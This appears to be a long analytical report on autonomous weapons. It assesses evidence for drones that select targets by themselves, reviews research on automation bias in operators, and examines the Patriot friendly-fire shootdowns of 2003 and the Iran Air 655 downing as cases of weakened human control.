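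Nobody watched the attack through the drones' cameras. Operators later sent piloted drones, which found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). The bodies are weak evidence that the autonomous drones killed the soldiers, because the area was heavily contested. Even if they did, two deaths would not amount to "everything". A Ukrainian commander said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and according to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that select and engage targets by themselves.

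Other tests are better documented. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that Ukraine's forces were trying out systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths had been reported by August 2026. In September, Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone had selected its target independently with the help of a map drawn by a person. The map shows how much a person can still decide when the machine makes the final choice. A test that sends drones against enemy soldiers is also an attack, and the law on attacks applies to it.

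The strongest candidate for a fully autonomous weapon in regular combat use is a Russian drone called the V2U. CSIS judged in 2026 that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, based mainly on drones that Ukrainian specialists had taken apart. Drones from June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems, so an operator could have had some contact with them, but those from October and November had no way to communicate. The V2U's onboard computer can run image-recognition software, which, together with the lack of communications, fits Ukrainian reports that the drone searches for and selects its own targets.

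CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. This incident is harder to interpret than the later wreckage because V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group.

The most detailed case is an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation of the attack by The New York Times. The group of about six drones had cameras but no antennas, and transmitted no radio signals. Each drone carried a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian experts examined the computer from the drone that hit the city and found unencrypted images of the terrain along the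 route, as well as code that they said showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

The drone's code matters more than its missing antenna, which proves that no operator could have stopped the drone but does not show who chose the target. American Tomahawk missiles already compared the ground below with stored images in the 1980s, as AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* notes, but people had chosen their targets. AIN's November 2026 investigation treats the existence of Russian weapons that hold a lock after losing their link as established, but attributes the reports of weapons that search for and choose targets to Ukrainian intelligence.

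The account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. The reporters photographed computers from two other drones that had failed to explode, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed people. Still, physical evidence from several drones supports the account, and there is far more of it than anyone has produced for the test near Chasiv Yar.

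The drone is harder to classify than the headlines suggest because it is unclear what counts as its target. According to The Insider, operators directed it to that particular petrol station, and the software then searched for propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. If the target was the station, a person selected it and the software only chose where to hit it, but if the target was a tank, the software selected it. The classification depends largely on whether the drone would have attacked a similar tank it passed on the way. The case is best recorded as one in which a person chose the place, the software chose the object, and nobody could intervene after launch.

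These drones were Molniyas, a family for which the table lists "person" under "select". Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That claim is doubtful, because CSIS had already written that Russia kept developing the V2U despite the civilian casualties it caused.

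Experts also disagree about whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous weapon, largely because they define full autonomy differently. In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande write that "despite the marketing noise", nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, and that the V2U comes closest. By this they mean a drone that takes a goal, plans its route, navigates without satellites, finds a target and decides how to strike. A Harpy would probably fail that test, and a mine certainly would, although both select and engage targets without further human intervention. Later in the same paper, they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". Under the select-and-engage definition, Russia has most likely used such drones in combat on a limited scale. Campaigners at the November 2026 talks in Geneva similarly told reporters that such drones had appeared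 in select instances but were not in widespread use, ABC News reported.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

An older case shows that a single sentence can settle little. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya between government forces and those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the panel's statement that convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or" by lethal autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. The panel added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

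News coverage reported this as the first autonomous killing, but the panel's wording does not establish that. The "or" means that ordinary piloted aircraft may have made the attacks. "Programmed to attack" describes how someone had set up the weapons and does not link any particular strike to that setting. A drone can also attack without a data link after an operator has locked its target, as the Molniya does. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests that the Kargu-2 searched for targets itself, but the passage gives no evidence that it did. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel spoke of possible use and did not say for certain that these weapons killed anyone.

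The presence of a Kargu-2 does not show that it attacked autonomously, because operators can fly it manually or autonomously, as KPBS (2021) reported. Its maker, STM, denied that it could strike autonomously at all, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. That denial does not settle the matter either, because STM had an obvious interest in making it after a critical UN report. To prove an autonomous attack, investigators would need the software and settings from a drone used in a known strike, or a log showing that no operator had designated the target, but the panel published neither.

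### Where classifications go wrong

Many of these disputes begin when someone rates the platform instead of the function. "The Molniya is semi-autonomous" was a fair description of the drones that CSIS studied, but a poor one of those that hit Zaporizhzhia. Others make the opposite mistake and call a drone autonomous because it flies itself, even though a person chooses everything it attacks. An entry that gives a weapon's name and one grade, with no mode or software version, is a sign that someone has rated the platform.

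Sales brochures create a different problem. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* observes that people often apply the word "autonomous" to machines that only follow pre-programmed steps. The Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, and such reports suggested that its software had controlled the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of the strike told CSIS that the Lancet's flight path looked like that of a drone under human control. A brochure's claim that a weapon is autonomous is suspect if it doesn't specify which step the software performs. Buyers should ask for that information, along with the conditions and the test results, and should be just as sceptical of a maker who plays down what a weapon can do.

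Rules of engagement can mislead even a careful inspector about what a weapon can do, because they describe only what the crew may let it do. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has advertised it with an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that a person must make the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on whether a military chooses to use that autonomy. This approach suits an inquiry into who decided on a particular strike, but not an assessment of what the drone could do next month, when a commander under pressure might change the order without modifying the drone.

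The record therefore needs one entry for what the machine can do and another for what the rules permit. If the only evidence for a "consent" grade is a manual, the inspector has graded the rules rather than the machine. She can test the machine on a firing range by presenting a target that matches its profile and not pressing the approval button. If it does not fire, she should find out who can change the setting that requires approval, and how quickly.

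## Testing whether an operator still judges

An inspector can test the operator in much the same way as the weapon, by giving her a wrong recommendation and seeing whether she rejects it. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1990s with students, pilots and, more recently, army cadets. Many participants accepted bad advice they had the means to reject. People also reject good advice, so a test has to count both errors.

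### How help from a machine weakens checking

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission means acting on wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. A drone operator commits one if she approves a strike on a bus that the software has marked as a troop carrier, although the video shows passengers getting off. An error of omission means missing something because the machine gave no warning. If the software normally flags hospitals near a target but misses one, an operator who no longer looks at the map will miss it too. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because the log contains no bad recommendation.

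In both cases, the operator relies on the machine's output instead of looking for evidence herself. Without software, she would have to look at the vehicle, compare it with what she knows and reach a conclusion. The software gives her a conclusion at the start, so she needs a reason to look further.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that people become complacent about monitoring a machine when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Monitoring a machine less closely when it rarely fails is reasonable up to a point. If one recommendation in fifty is wrong and a proper check takes a minute, the operator spends 50 minutes checking for every error she can hope to catch. She may stop checking because she has to answer the radio, even if she doesn't have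 much faith in the software.

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, declines even when a person has nothing else to do. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Yet designers who automate a job because people are unreliable at it often leave a person to watch the machine.

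Bainbridge also worried that operators lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. The machine also handles the easy cases, so the person gets only the hard ones and has had little practice for them. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring a system to controlling it. Someone who approves targets may become worse at recognising vehicles in poor footage after a year of looking at boxes that software has drawn.

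Finally, she knows less about the situation. An operator who has followed a convoy by hand for an hour may know that one lorry joined it late, after stopping at a school, while an operator who receives an alert about the same lorry knows only what is on the screen. Her judgement may be sound, but she has little information to apply it to.

These effects reinforce one another. An operator who watches less knows less about what is happening, so an independent check takes her longer and she becomes more inclined to skip it. Skipping checks gives her less practice, which makes the next one slower still. This is one way the drone operator who studied every video in March could have come to approve targets at a glance by September.

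### What people do with wrong advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known test and reported it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated it as a warning about modern cockpits. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce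 six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students using it followed these 65% of the time, although the correct information was on their screen. Only one student followed none of the six, and 23% followed all of them.

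On average, these students underrated the aid, estimating that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. An operator who says she distrusts her software may therefore still follow it, so an inspector should not accept her stated distrust as proof that she checks it.

The aid also improved the students' overall score. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about six on the twelve where the aid failed. At those rates, the advantage would disappear if the aid failed on roughly one event in five and the students relied on it as much as before. A better average may justify installing such an aid in a cockpit, but it is a poorer guide for strikes, because hitting a bus and missing an enemy lorry can count equally as mistakes in an average.

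The US Navy was developing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested how much help to give an operator choosing a missile for a newly discovered target. They trained 64 engineering students for an hour and a half and gave each of them two problems on paper. A table showed which missiles could reach the new target and how much time was left to redirect them. In one problem, the table also had circles shaded to show how well each of the three candidate missiles fitted the target. Half of the students had received intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account, which made the missile with the best-looking circle the wrong choice.

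The students decided significantly faster with the circles, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. Those who saw a wrong recommendation gave more wrong answers than those who saw a right one. This result is weaker than its reputation, because the students with the wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, so their problem may have been harder. The statistical test is also meant for paired answers, whereas the right and wrong recommendations seem to have gone to different students. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledged that they had not established cause and effect. They nevertheless left the recommendations out of their next prototype, in which the computer listed the usable missiles and a person chose among them.

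Sharkey cited Cummings's research as evidence against weapons whose operator approves the machine's choice. If he meant this experiment, it fits his argument badly, because the students chose among three ranked candidates, which is close to the arrangement he accepts. The result suggests that a ranked list can mislead people as well.

A study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), which Cummings and Guerlain describe, allows a cleaner comparison because some of the pilots in it had no aid. The pilots had to deal with ice forming on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no aid, those who received accurate advice did better and those who received wrong advice did worse, even though they could have found the right answer.

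### Training, experience and knowledge of AI

Training may not solve the problem, although armed forces tend to assume it will. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey report both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Adding a second person does not reliably help either, because automation bias also affects teams.

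In an experiment with two-person crews and people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following a wrong instruction) but not errors of omission (missing a problem the system didn't flag). This may be because operators can learn to question an instruction but have nothing to question when a warning fails to appear. Crews made both errors about as often as people working alone.

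Experience may make operators less likely to follow wrong advice, but not less likely to miss problems the software fails to flag. When Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong suggestions about breast X-rays, accuracy fell at every level of experience, though the less experienced seemed more likely to follow the software. Mosier and colleagues, however, found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces also contribute to automation bias, even among highly trained users such as pilots.

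In a review of the experiments, Lyell and Coiera (2016) reported that people made more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If an army improves its software, its operators could therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes. The total number of wrong strikes might still fall, because there would be fewer mistakes to catch.

Knowing about AI has a less straightforward effect. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The respondents identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look at each picture. They first gave their own answer, and in most rounds they then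 received advice that they could follow or ignore. The survey described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Among those whose adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, while people who know a little are overconfident in their understanding of it.

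The explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports it only in part. Changing an answer is not an error if the advice is right, and the main results do not separate right advice from wrong. The top of the curve is also based on few people. Three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Most respondents were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5. Respondents who couldn't tell the aircraft apart had little reason to prefer their own answers to a colleague's or a computer's.

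Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that the people who do this job in the military would probably perform much the same, but their later work casts doubt on that. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed errors only in the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

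When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had a predicted 8.3% chance of switching to it, compared with 18.2% for civilians. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the AI as extensively tested, but this description hardly affected civilians' answers.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they do not claim to have proved it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they had better reason to trust their own judgement. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. Timing may also have mattered, because the cadets took the test three years later, after ChatGPT had given many people their first experience of an AI system that could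 be confidently wrong. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign similar cadets to receive it or not.

### When people reject good advice

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance on a machine "misuse" and neglect of a useful one "disuse". Researchers usually call disuse of an algorithm that gives advice "algorithm aversion", meaning that people prefer their own judgement even when they have evidence that the algorithm's is better. The name comes from experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Disuse can be as deadly as misuse. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

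People in the nine-country survey resisted advice more than its title suggests. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted about half of all first answers. People changed their answers 23% of the time. If they did so only when the advice contradicted them, they kept their first answer in slightly more than half of those cases, even though most of them were barely better than chance at the task. Cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds, so by the same reasoning they kept their first answer more than 70% of the time when the advice contradicted it.

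Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians showed algorithm aversion in about 45% of easy rounds with AI advice, far more often than they showed automation bias. That figure should not be read as the share of good advice that people rejected, because it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with correct advice and who had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that people may keep their answer because they are confident in themselves, not because they distrust the machine.

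Automation bias is more likely when the software has a long record of being right, when the operator is busy, when checking takes effort and when she doubts her own ability. Algorithm aversion is more likely when she has recently seen the software fail or feels sure of her own answer. Frequent false alarms lead people to ignore a system. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people grew more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. The same operator might dismiss a new system after one conspicuous mistake, come to rely on it too much over months of good performance, and dismiss it again after the next mistake.

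### Two measures of reliance

A test of an operator should therefore report two numbers:

- The wrong-acceptance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that she accepts.
- The right-rejection rate is the share of right recommendations that she rejects.

Neither rate means much without the other, because an operator can get a perfect right-rejection rate of zero by approving everything, or a perfect wrong-acceptance rate of zero by refusing everything.

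Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The operator accepts 98% of the right ones, which is 882, and 85% of the wrong ones, which is 85. Of the 967 targets she approves, 8.8% are wrong, compared with 10% without her review. Her review prevents 15 wrong strikes but also 18 right ones.

The calculation works for any values. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *a* the wrong-acceptance rate and *r* the right-rejection rate, then:

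share of approved targets that are wrong = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

In the example, the share of accepted recommendations that are wrong is 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.882), or about 8.8%. If the operator accepted only 20% of the wrong recommendations and still accepted 98% of the right ones, this share would fall to 2.2%.

She agreed with the software 96.7% of the time, but that doesn't prove she has stopped thinking. The table compares her with two other invented operators who approve the same number of targets. One never makes a mistake and works with better software. The other approves 967 recommendations at random without looking at any of them.

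| | Flawless operator, better software | Operator in the example | Random approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| Recommendations approved | 96.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Wrong-acceptance rate | 0% | 85% | 96.7% |
| Right-rejection rate | 0% | 2% | 3.3% |
| Wrong targets among those approved | 0% | 8.8% | 10% |

A flawless operator, the operator in the example and one who approves at random all have the same approval rate, so that rate can't show who is judging. The flawless operator agrees with good software nearly all the time because the software is nearly always right. A useful sign of judgement is the gap between how often an operator accepts right recommendations and how often she accepts wrong ones. The gap is 100 percentage points for the flawless operator, 13 for the one in the example and zero for the one who approves at random.

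A high wrong-acceptance rate can have causes other than automation bias. The video may be so poor that anyone would mistake the bus for a troop carrier, even without the software. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can hide several different causes, and that training does not address all of them. To separate bias from difficulty, a tester needs to know how operators classify the same objects without a recommendation. If operators would have mistaken 80 of the 100 wrong targets for military ones anyway, the software's advice accounts for only about five of the 85 wrong approvals. If they would have mistaken 30, it accounts for about 55. Skitka's experiment allows this comparison only for missed events, because the students without the aid received no instructions they could have wrongly followed.

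Both measures also leave out errors of omission, because they count only what the operator does with recommendations. A tester has to count separately how often the operator misses a hospital or a friendly unit that the software failed to flag. The West Point experiment did not measure this kind of error, since respondents could change an answer only after receiving advice.

Operators of accurate software are hard to test because they see few wrong recommendations. If an operator accepts 85 out of 100 wrong recommendations, her long-run rate of accepting them probably lies between about 77% and 91%. If she accepts 8 out of 10, it could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. When one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, collecting 100 wrong ones takes about 10,000 recommendations, or 125 shifts at eighty per shift, and somebody has to find out which ones were wrong. A tester who doesn't want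 to wait that long must plant wrong recommendations in an exercise.

### From students and cadets to soldiers in combat

In these experiments, people accepted wrong advice they could have rejected, but how often they did so varied widely. Skitka's students followed 65% of the wrong instructions, while the cadets' predicted rate was about 8%. Much of this difference may come from the design of the tests. The students handled several tasks at once for more than an hour with an aid that was usually right, so they had time and reason to become complacent. The cadets looked at one aircraft at a time for ten rounds, with an adviser that had no record of success.

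The cadets also had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. Someone who has already called an aircraft friendly has to change her mind to follow advice that it is an enemy. A drone operator whose screen shows a marked box from the start never has to form a view of her own. She is closer to Skitka's students, so the cadets' low rate probably underestimates hers, although she knows far more about her job than the students knew about theirs.

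Combat could raise or lower the error rate. A soldier knows that people may die if she is wrong and that she may have to answer for it, and the students faced nothing comparable. She may also be exhausted and short of time. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, tested how people planned missile strikes with software. Under time pressure, participants used the automation more often but did not significantly change their strategy. Using it more often does not necessarily mean that their judgement got worse.

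The two errors also have different consequences in combat. In the aircraft survey, mistaking a friend for an enemy was no worse for a respondent than the reverse. A gun crew that rejects a correct warning of an incoming missile may die within seconds, so it might knowingly accept doubtful warnings. A commander could also order operators to follow the software. Kahn and colleagues point out that if such an order requires more trust than the software's accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the organisation, not with operator bias. The test scores would look the same in each case, so a tester also needs to know what orders the operators had and what they stood to lose.

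Another difference is that researchers know the right answer to every question they set, while an operator in a war may never learn whether the vehicle she approved as a target was a troop carrier. If she doesn't hear about the software's mistakes, she can't use them to correct her trust in it, and she is less likely to develop the aversion that follows a visible failure. This gives some reason to expect automation bias to be more common than aversion among people who approve distant targets.

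An inspector can learn from laboratory results which errors to look for and which conditions make them likely. To measure a particular unit's error rate, she has to test its operators on their own software, preferably late in a shift and with the usual number of proposals waiting.

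## How routine lowered the standard of control in air defence

How well operators check their software also depends on their superiors, who decide how long crews train and which mode the weapon runs in. Air defence has the longest record of such decisions, because armed forces have relied on automated systems to shoot down missiles since about 1980.

Militaries had a good reason to automate air defence, since an attack can leave little time for a human decision. A missile flying at 700 metres a second that a ship detects at 15 kilometres arrives about 21 seconds later. If the ship has to hit the missile at least 3 kilometres away, it must do so within 17 seconds, and an interceptor flying at 1,000 metres a second needs three of those seconds to get there. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, give a response time of around six seconds, from detection to engagement, for several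 short-range systems. That leaves about eight seconds for a person to notice the alert, check it and decide.

Lack of time explains why these systems have an automatic mode, but it doesn't fully explain their worst accidents. The crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide, while the captain who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 had more than three minutes.

### How Patriot's automatic mode became normal

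Patriot is an American missile system that defends against both aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how using the automatic mode went from an exception to a habit. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

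An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the rules for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes, because it would fire only in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, where there are friendly aircraft and many more ambiguous objects. Early studies that Hawley took part in supported the view that its rules were too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning unreliable in unusual situations. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

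In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scud missiles, because engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to control each step. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war, but it had overestimated the system's success. According to Bode and Watts, official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put the share below 9%. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

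The Army nevertheless kept using automatic mode, gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the developers of the system and its training. By his account, a specialist on the Army's investigation of the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

Hawley's account presents him as having been right, but other evidence supports it. A Defense Science Board task force, quoted by Bode and Watts, found that crews had operated Patriot largely automatically and had learned to trust its software. It also found that the system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

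### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British inquiry, reported in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The system's criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land.

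The crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was flying straight at them. They then used an identification system that sends a coded signal and gets an automatic reply from friendly aircraft. The Tornado did not reply to the encrypted signal, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and knew little about what else was in the air.

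The Patriot crew fired in self-defence. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it. But the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and this crew had practised more on generic threats than on spotting false alarms.

It is unclear whether the Patriot crew showed automation bias when they acted on the wrong classification. The students in Skitka's flight experiment had the right answer on their gauges, but nothing on the crew's screens contradicted the machine, and their one independent check seemed to confirm the classification. The best check they had left was to wait, which their training discouraged. More sceptical operators with the same equipment and orders might well have fired too.

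US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This means a crew could follow every rule and still shoot down a friendly aircraft. The British inquiry listed the rules of engagement among the contributory factors.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but told units to keep their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready.

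On 2 April, Patriot falsely detected a ballistic missile, an error investigators later blamed on electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once the launchers were ready, the system fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, whom The Register (2004) names as Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed instantly.

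Putting the launchers on standby should have given people more control. It moved "engage" from "veto" towards "consent" in the seven-step record, because no missile would launch until a person acted. But the person who released the missile did so by giving an order about readiness, without realising that it amounted to permission to fire. An inspector who checked only for a human act before the launch would have missed this, so she would also need to ask whether the person knew what the act would do.

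Automation bias explains little of this accident. The director may have believed the false track too readily, but the fatal mistake was about which mode the weapon was in. Not everyone trusted the system blindly, either. Bode and Watts quote a reporter who was with Patriot units during the war and described operators wondering whether the targets on their screens were real. On 25 March, a week before the F/A-18 was lost, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery after finding that its radar had locked onto him.

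Patriot made eleven engagements in that war, and two of them (18%) hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 48%. Even 5% would be very high for a weapon used near friendly aircraft.

### What the Army changed, and what an inspector could have seen

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017. The organisation had gone from trusting Patriot too much to hardly using it, as a single operator might after a conspicuous failure.

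The Army also increased oversight of firing decisions and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley reports that the same kinds of mistake still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

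Much of the decline before 2003 would have been visible in records. An inspector could have compared the original guidance on automatic mode with how units ran the system. She could also have checked whether training hours and time in the job had fallen since 1991, what anyone had done about the near misses, and what instructors were grading. Hawley says that training concentrated on "rote drills", which a crew can pass without ever judging the machine to be wrong.

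Air defence systems were supposed to operate under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. Hawley found that officials thought a "warm body" at the console was enough. He links the requirement to an American law that demanded an "affirmative human decision" before certain defences could fire. The text he quotes covers only strategic defences against missiles in the early part of their flight, so the law probably never applied to Patriot. In his view, a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the rules require.

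### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft and ships at once and controls the weapons. Unlike in the Patriot cases, the system's data were right, but the crew misreported them. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered.

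The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that Iran's air force also used. The airliner flew towards the ship and did not answer its warnings. The crew had reason to fear waiting too long. In May 1987 the captain of another American warship, the USS Stark, had held fire against an Iraqi jet, and its missiles killed 37 of his crew.

An operator on the Vincennes detected a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from a military aircraft still on the ground, because the device's search range did not follow the airliner automatically and the operator had to move it by hand. The crew labelled the contact an F-14. One officer jumped up and told the captain that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. By the time the ship fired, what the crew believed about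 the airliner differed from the recorded data on every important point.

| | Aegis recordings at launch | The ship's report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Military transponder code | None | One linked to Iranian F-14s |

The sailor who kept reporting that the aircraft was descending had a display that showed it climbing. A Navy medical team suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts information to fit what he already believes. The officer advising the captain also had the correct altitude on his console, but passed on the report without looking at it. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The captain learned of the threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and spent most of that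 time dealing with the gunboats. The inquiry concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

Kahn and colleagues write that the combat system correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the inquiry states that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It supplied measurements that people had to interpret, so saying that the crew rejected good advice would be too simple.

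The displays also made mistakes easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American aircraft far away. Bode and Watts think this change helped cause the altitude error, which the inquiry could not explain. The inquiry's timeline offers some support for a mix-up between the two tracks. About two minutes before launch, an operator briefly called up the old number and would have seen an aircraft flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew later reported for the airliner. But that aircraft was at 11,900 feet, so the timeline does not explain the reported 7,800 feet.

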